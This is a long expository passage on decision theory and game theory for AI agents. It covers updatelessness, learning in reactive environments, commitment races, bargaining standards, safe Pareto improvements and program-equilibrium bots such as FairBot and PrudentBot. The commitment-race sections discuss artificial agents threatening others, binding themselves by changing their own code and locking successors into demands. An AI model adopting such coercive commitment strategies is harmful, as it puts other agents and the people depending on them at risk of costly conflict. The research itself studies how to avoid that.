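If the human writes *h*, the agent's best reply is 10 − *h*, so the human gets *h*. He stops at 9 because if he wrote 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0. The human therefore acts as the leader, with the agent as his follower. Soares and Fallenstein compare his ignorance to a "first mover advantage" and find it unsatisfactory that being better at prediction should harm an agent.

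The agent would do better with a policy of always writing 5, if the human knew about it. The human could then get $5 by writing 5 and nothing by writing more, so each would get $5. A policy of always writing 9 would leave the human with $1. But if the human has already written 9, and would have done so whatever the agent's policy was, the agent can only choose between $1 and nothing.

Suppose a fraction *w* of the humans the agent may meet would learn its policy and respond to it, while the rest would write 9 regardless. If the agent always writes 5, it earns 5*w* dollars on average. If it always gives in, everybody writes 9 and it earns $1. Always writing 5 is better if *w* is above one fifth.

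The agent should therefore do some computation before it fixes its policy, because it needs to know how people like this human would respond to different policies. Simulating him could help it find out. It goes wrong if it runs a single simulation, takes the 9 as given and never considers whether he would have written something else for a less accommodating opponent.

### Learning in surroundings that react

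An agent that doesn't have anyone's source code has to learn from experience how others respond to its policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines how standard learning algorithms perform in this situation. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, the next state and reward depend on the current state and the agent's action. In the paper's model, called a Newcomblike decision process, they may also depend directly on the agent's policy.

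The motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose its makers run a trial in which it chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. The trial may show that careful driving is well worth the extra travel time. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they are careful, drivers may cut in front of them and refuse to give way. The trial compared two actions under one policy, and its results may not hold under another.

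Bell and colleagues considered learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is worth 10 if it is full, and the transparent box is worth 5. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*, the same probability with which the agent takes only that box. The average reward is then

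$$10p+5(1-p)=5+5p$$

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But at any given *p*, a learner that tries both actions finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more. It therefore takes both more often, and the predictor fills the box less often. If the learner converges, it converges to *p* = 0, where it earns 5.

More generally, Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps trying every action and its policy converges, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is among the best available given how the environment responds to that policy. A learner that stops experimenting only has to meet a weaker condition, so it could settle on taking one box because it no longer checks what taking both would pay.

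In the game of Chicken above, "always straight" and "always swerve" are both ratifiable against a best replier. When the agent always goes straight, the other driver swerves, so going straight yields 4 and swerving would yield 3. When the agent always swerves, the other driver goes straight, so swerving yields 2 and going straight would yield 0. A learner that tries going straight only occasionally may crash each time and conclude that it should swerve. To find the policy that yields 4, it would have to go straight more than a third of the time, for long enough to change the other driver's expectations.

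Some learners never settle on a policy. In the old puzzle Death in Damascus, Death will be waiting tomorrow in whichever city, Damascus or Aleppo, he predicts the agent will choose. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death chooses each city with the same probability as the agent does, so the best policy is to toss a fair coin and survive half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't converge to this policy, because whichever city it favours becomes more dangerous. Learners that randomise more smoothly did better in a variant with unequal payoffs, where they usually reached the best policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. In experiments on a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss is ten times as bad as a win is good, and the opponent copies the agent's probabilities, the learners swung between moves in ever longer cycles.

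The other agents need not respond optimally to the agent's policy. Bell and colleagues note that human drivers may misjudge small chances of a crash and usually have only a rough idea of how a self-driving car behaves. Their model allows any reaction to the policy, whereas a Stackelberg game would require the drivers to respond rationally.

The 2021 paper also mentions a more direct method, learning the value of whole policies instead of separate actions. In Chicken, such a learner would score "always swerve" at 2 and "always straight" at 4 and choose correctly, as long as the other driver had time to learn each policy before the learner scored it. It was unclear in 2021 how practical this would be. Caspar Oesterheld, who co-wrote the paper, has since worked with others on the similarity experiments of 2022 and on imperfect memory, which the paper had suggested adding to its model. Cooper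 and colleagues' dependence functions, from 2024, also allow environments that react irrationally to a policy, but their agent knows the function from the start and doesn't have to learn it from experience.

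## Several updateless agents with different goals

An agent that commits to going straight in Chicken does well only if the other driver is willing to swerve. If the other driver is also trying to lead, the leader's method fails. Each agent must work out the other's reply to each of its own policies before choosing one, so neither can finish its calculation until the other has.

Each driver could start by assuming that the other will make a best reply. With the payoffs used earlier, both then choose "always straight", expecting 4, but both get 0. Exact copies with the same input would avoid the crash because a single policy sets both actions, whereas drivers with different programs and goals each choose their own policy. If the copies go straight with probability *p*, each expects 3(1 − *p*²), which is highest at *p* = 0.

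Adding the option to wait and see whether the other driver has committed doesn't help. Suppose an agent that waits will swerve if the other has committed to going straight, and that if both wait, both swerve. Two agents who wait then get 3 each, one who commits alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 2, and two who commit get nothing. These are the payoffs of the original game, with "wait" in place of "swerve", so deciding whether to commit is as hard as deciding whether to swerve.

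A UDT agent can still calculate an answer from its prior. If it thinks the other driver will commit with probability *r*, committing is worth 4(1 − *r*) and waiting is worth 3 − *r*, so it should commit if *r* is below 1/3. Two agents who both put *r* at 0.2 will commit, each expecting 3.2, and get 0. If both put *r* at 0.5, they will wait and each get 3. UDT doesn't specify which of these priors they should have.

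### Choosing without looking

Demski argued in 2019, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, that this difficulty comes from the core idea of UDT. Every decision theory has to deal with players who choose at the same time. But an agent that updates can use its past experience to guess what the others will do, as a visitor to a new country can watch which side of the road people drive on. A UDT agent chooses its policy before taking any observations into account. Demski compares this to a group of people who try to coordinate by writing their decisions on slips of paper without seeing what the others write.

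The agent's policy can depend on what it will see. For example, "Drive on whichever side the others use" is a good policy if the others have already settled on a side. But if the others are all following this policy too, none of them has chosen a side for the agent to observe.

Demski then asks how players come to expect the same equilibrium. In most accounts, they play the game many times, in fact or in imagination. In fictitious play, for example, each player assumes that the other will keep acting with the frequencies seen so far, and makes the best reply. This can still go badly if two drivers in Chicken start with the same expectations, because they then always make the same choice. Each goes straight whenever the other has done so in less than a third of the rounds. In the long run they crash in a third of the rounds and swerve in the rest, for an average payoff of 2.

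Repetition also changes the game, because players who expect to meet again can reward and punish each other. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them a higher average payoff than the minimum the others could hold it to. In Hofstadter's prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. Two players could cooperate in every round and get 3 each. They could also get stuck in an arrangement where one always cooperates and the other defects every second round, for averages of 1.5 and 4. The exploited player keeps cooperating because if it ever defected, the other would defect forever, and it would then get at most 1 per round.

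So learning makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to avoid bad equilibria. Learning also requires them to update on something, even if only the results of their own reasoning. Demski still thinks agents should be updateless about facts of the world, but he no longer thinks this makes sense for logical uncertainty. He is uncomfortable with treating the two so differently.

Finally, Demski argues that agents with different makers have no guarantee of sharing a prior, whereas the instances of a single agent all inherit the same one. People's beliefs largely agree because they have long experience of the same world, but an updateless agent sets that experience aside. Demski raises the same objection to moral theories that ask people to choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society, because a person behind one veil can't tell which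 veil the others are behind. He suggests that agents might instead learn from experience when to act updatelessly, which could make their starting points more alike, but he is unsure whether this would help them coordinate.

Each agent also wants to settle its policy early, and to keep it simple enough to predict, so that others will take it into account. But choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing a single action, so the agents have less time to make a harder decision. One reader doubted that thinking longer could ever be a weakness, because the agent can deliberately crash into a clever opponent who makes himself unable to swerve, and an opponent who foresees this won't try it. Another reader replied that he would go straight against a proof-searching agent able to simulate him, since it would find out that he goes straight and conclude that it should swerve. He would be exploiting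 the agent in the same way as the human who writes nine.

### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo named this kind of competition in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it has enough of a reputation to protect. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins. "First" refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other, so an agent that has merely worked out what the other is committed to has already lost.

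Agents that only want to protect themselves can have the same problem. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define a fair share differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

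The two standards can give very different divisions. Suppose Ann and Ben have to divide 100 acres. Ann values every acre at 1, while Ben values his first 50 acres at 2 each and any further land at nothing, so each could gain at most 100. The Nash solution gives them 50 acres each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann about 67 acres and Ben about 33, so that each gains about 67. If Ann has committed to fight for her Kalai–Smorodinsky share and Ben for his Nash share, each sees the other as the bully, and together they claim about 117 acres.

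Kokotajlo argues that agents clever enough to make such commitments may still make them before they see the war coming. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each does better by committing sooner. He also expects artificial agents to be more exposed than people, because they may be able to bind themselves by changing their own code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately couldn't make herself do it. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, and he doesn't predict disaster as the normal outcome.

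Yudkowsky doubts that highly intelligent agents would race to commit first. He says he invented timeless decision theory because he didn't believe two such agents would have no choice but to defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma. He recommends being equally suspicious of a story in which two agents divide $10 and whichever commits first, in the order of reasoning, takes $9. Kokotajlo hopes Yudkowsky is right, but is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. The comparison is only partly encouraging. Both prisoners prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so a shared line of reasoning can lead both to cooperate, but when two agents divide $10, any change to the split that helps one hurts the other.

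### The price of responding to others

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updatelessness about logic, argued in 2024 that agents face a trade-off that no known theory removes. An agent that bases its action on what it learns about another agent can respond well, but the other agent can exploit this. In the game of Chicken, a driver who always checks the other's move and replies to it will never crash, but anyone who knows this will go straight. Ignoring the other driver's move prevents this exploitation, but two drivers who both do so will crash.

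Calculation involves the same trade-off. Suppose Omega runs the counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for the $100 if the digit is even. An agent that works out the digit and lets its answer depend on it will refuse to pay. The agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything and deciding afterwards which facts to use because, as Soto points out, that decision would depend on everything it had learned. If the agent fixed a rule for the decision beforehand, it would be relying on its prior again.

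Yudkowsky replied that agents who are afraid of information didn't match his understanding of updatelessness. An updateless agent responds to what it learns in the way its past self would have wanted, so it never has to stay ignorant, except perhaps where some perverse agent punishes it for knowing something. Soto agreed, and said he had exaggerated the fear to illustrate his point. His problem was that the agent must decide in advance which of its actions will depend on which information. No rule settles this for every prior, so agents with different priors will decide differently and may fail to coordinate.

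The two drivers who put *r* at 0.2 show why Yudkowsky's reply isn't enough. Neither is afraid to look, but even if they watched each other until the last second, both would go straight, because each judged beforehand that going straight was its best policy whatever it saw.

Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily help them, according to Soto. Some tasks have a fixed difficulty, so an agent does better at them as it improves, but avoiding these conflicts is more like trying to beat a copy of oneself at Go, where the opponent improves too. Smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a little more than the other side. Soto thought it less likely than not that most superintelligent agents would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and reliably avoid such races.

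One reader of Soto's post proposed that agents should update on calculations but not on observations. Thinking clearly would then never put them at a disadvantage, and a commitment race would end reasonably. The reader accepted the drawback that such an agent refuses to pay in the mugging with the digit of pi. Soto objected that other agents might not accept the same restriction if they saw an advantage in breaking it.

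Another reader wanted to make bullying unprofitable. In Chicken, the agent would first offer to let a shared coin toss decide who swerves, which is worth 3 to each driver on average. If it finds that the other driver has committed to going straight, it goes straight too with probability *x*. The other driver then expects 4(1 − *x*), so bullying earns less than the coin toss if *x* is above 1/4. At *x* = 1/4, the agent's own expected payoff against a committed driver falls from 2 to 1.5. This policy can deter a driver who has not yet committed and can foresee the response. But as Soto pointed out, the other driver may have her own standard of fairness and her own policy of punishing departures from it, as Ann and Ben do.

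### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent could also keep its commitments while remaining willing to correct the prior they were based on. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, developed this idea for agents who haven't yet thought of every relevant possibility. When a new possibility occurs to such an agent, it asks what prior probability it should have given that possibility. It then follows the policy that is best under the corrected prior, out of those consistent with its past actions. Unlike in ordinary updating, the agent still doesn't treat its observations as evidence about which world it is in.

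In one version of Chicken, a predictor foresees Alice's policy and moves first. Alice gets 0 if he swerves and she goes straight, −1 if he goes straight and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. At first she plans to go straight whatever he does, because she has only thought of a normal predictor, who would swerve if he foresaw that plan. Then he goes straight, and it occurs to her that some predictors might be crazy and go straight no matter what.

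Let *c* be the prior probability that Alice now thinks she should have given to a crazy predictor. Under her corrected prior, going straight is worth −10*c* and swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve if *c* is above 0.1. If *c* is 0.05, she goes straight, even though a normal predictor who had foreseen this would have swerved, which suggests that she is about to crash into a crazy one.

Others can also exploit an agent's open-mindedness. If *c* is above 0.1, a normal predictor can foresee that going straight will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he goes straight and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues consider a stricter agent that returns to its original plan whenever revising it would allow this exploitation. The stricter agent deters normal predictors but crashes into every crazy one. They show that no rule can always be both optimal by the corrected prior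 and immune to this exploitation, and they prefer the optimal rule.

Their proposal therefore makes commitments less reckless but doesn't end the race, because each driver now has a reason to seem crazy. Macé and colleagues don't settle how the agent should assign its corrected priors or handle new logical possibilities. They also recognise that an open-minded agent may want to become permanently closed-minded if a fixed policy is easier for others to predict.

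Demski defended open-mindedness in 2024 with the example of a repeated mugging, in which Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 on the basis of the same coin toss. By the original prior, each request is as good a deal as the first, so an agent that never revises its prior will keep paying as long as Omega keeps asking.

Demski proposed an explicit rule in *Geometric UDT* (2025). He imagines a machine that doesn't yet know whether its makers value puppies or rainbows and thinks the two equally likely. It will soon find out, and can then fill the world with either. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are the right value, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. The makers care just as much about what the machine would have done in the other case.

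| Policy | Worth if puppies are right | Worth if rainbows are right | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make whichever is right | 90 | 100 | 95 |

A UDT machine always makes rainbows, even after learning that its makers wanted puppies. Demski's rule instead treats the choice of policy as a bargain between the two hypotheses. The fallback is to do what an updating agent would do and make whichever the makers wanted. The machine adopts another policy only if it maximises the product of the two hypotheses' gains over that fallback. The rule excludes always making rainbows, because the puppy hypothesis would lose 90. In this example no policy improves on the fallback for both hypotheses, so the machine keeps to it. If puppies were twice as easy to make where the makers wanted rainbows, and rainbows twice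 as easy where they wanted puppies, both hypotheses would gain from a swap, and the machine would make puppies in the first case and rainbows in the second.

A reader objected that if the makers care equally about both worlds, always making rainbows is the right policy. Demski answered that the makers truly value either puppies or rainbows, and that his rule is better by their true values in either case. This is correct when the alternative is an agent that updates. When the alternative is ordinary UDT, it is correct only if the makers truly value puppies, because if they value rainbows they get 200 from UDT and 100 from the bargain.

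Demski himself points out a flaw in the rule. If two of the hypotheses are exact opposites, no policy can benefit both, so the product of the gains is at most zero. The rule then ranks the fallback equal to a policy that helps every other hypothesis without hurting these two.

Bargaining between one agent's hypotheses also doesn't lead two agents to an agreement. They may start with different lists of hypotheses, and the rule doesn't make them bargain with each other. A summary of the subject that Demski edited in May 2026, also called *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, lists no later proposal.

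### Making conflict cheaper

Other researchers accept that agents may commit to incompatible demands, and look for ways to reduce the damage. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), considers two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each system needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the parties' bargaining strategies that makes every party better off, whatever the original strategies were. For example, the two systems could agree in advance that if their demands clash, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

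Neither side has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of fairness, which helps when the dispute is about what is fair. But the agreement is safe only if the parties don't become more aggressive because conflict now does less harm. DiGiovanni warns that the parties may not adopt such agreements at all. AI systems, or the people overseeing them, may already have made commitments that rule out such agreements, or may weaken the other side's incentive to agree. It can also be hard to find out whether a safe improvement exists. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. It gives efficient algorithms for some cases, but proves that other cases are NP-hard or at least as hard as telling whether two graphs have the same structure.

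*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence), a LessWrong post from April 2025, made the more optimistic argument that an agent can easily resist the other side's influence by not simulating it until after committing. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. He kept a weaker claim, that if both sides race and their demands overlap only slightly, his method can stop the overlap from escalating into disaster. A researcher whom Clifton had mentored proposed a mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each agent can confirm or withdraw its own after seeing what the others have decided, but he acknowledged that the delay would by itself start new races.

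### A defector among copies

In the cases so far, the agents do badly because they fail to coordinate. Dai posed a puzzle in 2023 in which updateless agents coordinate perfectly and still do worse than a defector. Take two copies of a UDT agent and one causal decision theorist, who always defects. Two of the three, chosen at random, play Hofstadter's prisoner's dilemma once, and neither knows whom it is facing. A copy that plays is equally likely to meet the other copy or the defector, so its two options are worth

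$$EU(\text{cooperate})=\tfrac12\cdot 3+\tfrac12\cdot 0=1.5\qquad EU(\text{defect})=\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 1=1$$

The copies should cooperate. The defector can only meet a copy, so it gets 5 whenever it plays. If it became a third copy, everybody would cooperate and it would get 3. In a larger population, the copies should cooperate if the chance of meeting another copy is more than one third, and a few defectors can get high payoffs by playing against them.

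Dai thinks this removes one of the main arguments for UDT, that agents who follow other theories would want to switch to it. He thinks the example is less contrived than one in which Omega punishes agents just for using UDT.

Slepnev suggested that group size explains the result, because the copies act for a large group and the defector acts only for itself. Dai replied that the situation isn't symmetrical, since a lone UDT agent among two causal agents gets 1, the same as they do, and gains nothing from being in the minority. Slepnev answered that one should compare two groups that can both coordinate internally but care only about their own members. The larger group would then cooperate and the smaller one would defect.

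Another reader made a similar point with a population made up entirely of UDT agents, 99 in blue rooms and one in a red room. If the agent in the red room has always known where it is, it knows it will meet only agents from blue rooms, and it can defect and get 5. If the agents chose their policy before anyone assigned the rooms, they would reject this plan, because it lowers the average payoff from 3 to 2.99.

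The defector therefore gains because its choice isn't linked to the majority's and the majority can't tell it apart from their own members, not because it follows a better theory. This makes the example less damaging to UDT, but it doesn't restore the argument that Dai had lost, because an agent in the defector's position still has no selfish reason to convert to UDT.

Kosoy replied that no decision theory could produce a unique, ideal outcome in every game. Under any sensible theory, a driver in Chicken swerves when the opponent is a rock with "straight" written on it. Suppose an ideal theory, X, gave a unique outcome in every game. When two followers of X play each other, the outcome must treat them alike, for instance by letting a shared coin decide who swerves. With the payoffs above, each then gets 3 on average. But the rock gets 4 against a follower of X, which is more than a second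 follower would get.

This isn't a contradiction, since X could be a consistent theory whose followers would sometimes be better off as rocks. But the example shows that one can't require the best theory to beat every alternative against every opponent. Dai wasn't satisfied, because his puzzle concerns a reasoning agent with grounds to reject UDT, and a rock isn't a decision theory.

Kosoy then sketched agents that start by demanding their highest possible payoff and gradually lower their demands until some group of them can guarantee its members' demands. How fast they lower them depends partly on their priors. She expected that a causal agent could adopt some version of this method without doing worse, but she withdrew some of her earlier claims and described the idea as half-baked. She regards the choice of prior as subjective, because each prior does well in some environments and badly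 in others. Dai had said that such an answer would leave him unsatisfied.

### Whether other agents need rules of their own

Slepnev concludes from such cases that game theory won't reduce to decision theory, because which player does best depends on which other players exist, and so does the answer to any question about how to choose the best player. He compares hoping for a reduction to going back from Einstein to Newton. He thinks the useful work is to find the natural boundary of decision theory, with single-player problems and common-interest games inside it and the prisoner's dilemma outside.

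Demski accepts that no strategy works well against every opponent, just as none works well in every environment. Single-agent decision theory can still identify the best strategy given the agent's uncertainty. He finds Nash equilibrium less satisfying because it assumes that the players somehow know which equilibrium they are in, even when a game has several. He wants a "naturalistic" game theory, in which an agent reasons about other agents with the same principles it applies to everything else.

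Slepnev answered that game theory has no special rules for reasoning about agents, because it applies whether or not the players reason. For example, it applies to side-blotched lizards, whose males come in three types with different mating strategies. When players do reason, game theory shows that no single player can reason its way out of certain situations. He therefore sees game theory as an upper bound on what any decision theory could achieve.

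These positions conflict less than they seem to. Demski wants to know what a driver in Chicken should do, and Slepnev's upper bound doesn't settle that. A driver using UDT can calculate what to do once it has a value for *r*, the probability that the other driver will commit, just as it would with any other uncertain fact. Demski's naturalistic theory would have to explain how each driver should estimate *r*, knowing that the other is making a similar estimate. Even a complete explanation would stay within Slepnev's bound, because the drivers still couldn't both go straight and get 4. Demski gives a significant probability to the search ending in a "zoo of solutions", with no single best one.

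## Agents that can read each other's programs

A driver in Chicken who can read the other driver's program may not need to guess *r*. She can work out what the program will do, although that may depend on her own program. Game theorists study such cases by having each player submit a computer program that receives the other program's source code and returns an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player can do better by changing only their own.

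### Programs that recognise their own code

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. His example for the prisoner's dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Two economists had each described such a program in the 1980s. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues named this program CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014).

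```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent == own_source_code:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

With Hofstadter's payoffs, two players who both submit CliqueBot get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

Changing a single character in one of the programs breaks this equilibrium. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of adding a comment, which doesn't change what the program does. The two programs are then no longer identical, so they defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to know about each one in advance.

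Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs, similar to the one for repeated games. Suppose the row player's program always cooperates and the column player's program tosses a coin to decide, except that each defects if the other's code isn't exactly what the players agreed. The row player averages 1.5 and the column player averages 4. This is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches programs gets at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

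CliqueBot adds little to UDT, which already recommends cooperating with an exact copy. A program that can cooperate with programs its author has never seen would be more useful.

### Cooperating because of a proof

If two programs each try to copy the other's move by simulating it, neither finishes running. LaVictoire and colleagues use proofs instead of simulation. Their FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

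Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Slepnev first showed in 2012, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of the question of what two such programs would do. After a few minutes' discussion, about 95% predicted that the programs would find no proof and defect.

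The reason is Löb's theorem, which also produced the spurious proof in Slepnev's example. Let ⊢ φ mean that a system such as Peano arithmetic proves φ, and let □φ be the statement, within the system, that φ has a proof. The theorem is then

$$\text{if }\vdash \Box\varphi\to\varphi,\ \text{ then }\vdash\varphi$$

In words, if the system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it can prove φ itself. Critch illustrates how strange this is with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. Anyone who trusts arithmetic will agree that if the conjecture is provable, it is true. But if arithmetic could prove that, it could also prove the conjecture.

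The usual proof constructs a sentence ψ that refers to itself and says "if ψ is provable, then φ".

1. If ψ has a proof, the system can check that proof and so can also prove that ψ is provable. Together with what ψ says, this gives a proof of φ. The system can follow this argument, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption, the system proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □ψ → φ.
3. This is exactly what ψ says, so the system has proved ψ.
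4. The system can check that proof too, so it proves □ψ, and φ follows by step 2.

Now take two FairBots written by different people. Let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Peano arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
&(\Box B\to A)\wedge(\Box A\to B) &&\text{from the two programs' code}\\
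&\Box(A\wedge B)\to(\Box A\wedge\Box B) &&\text{a proof of both proves each}\\
&\Box(A\wedge B)\to(A\wedge B) &&\text{from the two lines above}\\
&A\wedge B &&\text{by Löb's theorem}
\end{aligned}$$

Both FairBots find the proof they are looking for, so both cooperate. They don't need to be alike in any other respect. They can be written in different programming languages, and can even search for proofs in different formal systems, if those systems have enough in common. A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium, since a player who switches to a program that defects gets 1.

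What a program does when it finds no proof matters a great deal. Critch and colleagues study a mirror image of FairBot called CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than FairBot because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the same argument such a proof exists.

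### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get the 5. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

| Opponent | FairBot gets | PrudentBot gets |
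|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 5 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot makes its second check in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this axiom to prove, for example, that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that there is no such proof requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. If PrudentBot used plain Peano arithmetic for both checks, it couldn't cooperate with itself.

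LaVictoire and colleagues use the example of a person with a cold to argue against seeing FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a virtue. The person would prefer to stay at home and not infect anyone. The virus could have mutated and put him in hospital, where it would have had a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but this was never likely. Formally, he is in a prisoner's dilemma with a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks he should cooperate with the virus by infecting his friends. An agent therefore needs some way to decide which things in the world deserve cooperation, and PrudentBot does this by testing whether the opponent's cooperation is conditional.

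### Proofs of limited length

FairBot and PrudentBot are idealisations, because no actual program can check whether a proof exists when there is no limit on its length. Critch's bounded FairBot searches only proofs of at most *k* characters. If *k* is too small, it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates, and so defects even against CooperateBot.

The ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't help here, since the proof it promises may be too long. Critch therefore proved a version for bounded searches. Let □ₙ*p* mean that *p* has a proof of at most *n* characters. Then

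$$\text{if }\vdash\forall k\,\bigl(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k)\bigr),\ \text{ then }\vdash\forall k>\hat{k},\ p(k)\ \text{ for some }\hat{k}$$

provided that *f*(*k*) grows fast enough. In the later treatment by Critch and colleagues, it only has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*, which is roughly the number of characters needed to write *k* down. For two bounded FairBots, *p*(*k*) says that they cooperate and *f*(*k*) is simply *k*, so they cooperate whenever *k* is large enough. Their limits don't have to be equal. The result also covers any other pair of programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof, within suitable limits, that the opponent cooperates.

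The search could still take far too long, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that programs may try proofs in any order, and that a program that tries the right one first finishes in a fraction of a second. They acknowledge that gaining this speed makes the programs less flexible, since the right proof depends on how the other program is written. A bounded FairBot will also defect against a cooperative program whose code is too complicated for it to analyse.

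In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled what happens when a bounded FairBot meets a CUPOD with the same limit. They used one particular proof system and checked their results in Lean 4, a language for computer-verified mathematics. The system treats the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" alike, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Because this swap also turns FairBot into CUPOD, the two must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. With Hofstadter's payoffs, FairBot gets 5 and CUPOD gets nothing.

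Critch and colleagues had conjectured this outcome, but saw that the symmetry argument fails if the proof checker treats the two letters differently. The new proof uses a system whose checker treats them the same, so the result holds for that system but not for every system.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt. LaVictoire and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for bounded programs with the right parameters, but PrudentBot's second check may require a proof that another program's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof may need more characters than that search allows. The only remedy is to raise the bounded program's limit, and nobody knows by how much in general. The answer depends on an open problem about how long a system's proof must be to show that none of its own proofs up to a given length reaches a contradiction.

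### Simulating the opponent

In 2019, Oesterheld found another way to stop the endless regress. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and makes the same move.

```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability epsilon:
        return "cooperate"
    return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first again, and so on. Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so a chain has *n* runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ε, and its average length is 1/ε. At ε = 0.05 the average is 20 runs, counting the original one, and fewer than 1% of chains go beyond 100. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the move of the run it started, so both players always cooperate and get 3 each.

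Suppose one player instead submits a program that sometimes defects against this one. The calculation is the same as for Kundu and colleagues' similar players, with 1 − ε in place of the probability *b* that the other player makes the same change. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the player can't gain by switching if ε is at most 1/3, so two such programs are then in equilibrium. Unlike FairBot, this program can lose to a defector. At ε = 0.05, it averages 0.95 against a program that always defects, which averages 1.2.

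Simulation is easier to use than proofs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output, whereas simulating an opponent only requires running it.

The method fails with three players. A program that simulates two others starts an average of 2 − 2ε new runs, or 1.9 at ε = 0.05, and each of those does the same, so the simulations tend to multiply rather than end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving each program a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. The program counts how many come before the first number below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the players, giving them the same sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front. Every simulated program then has a lower count, so the nesting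 must end. The program can treat the results as the history of a repeated game and respond to all of it.

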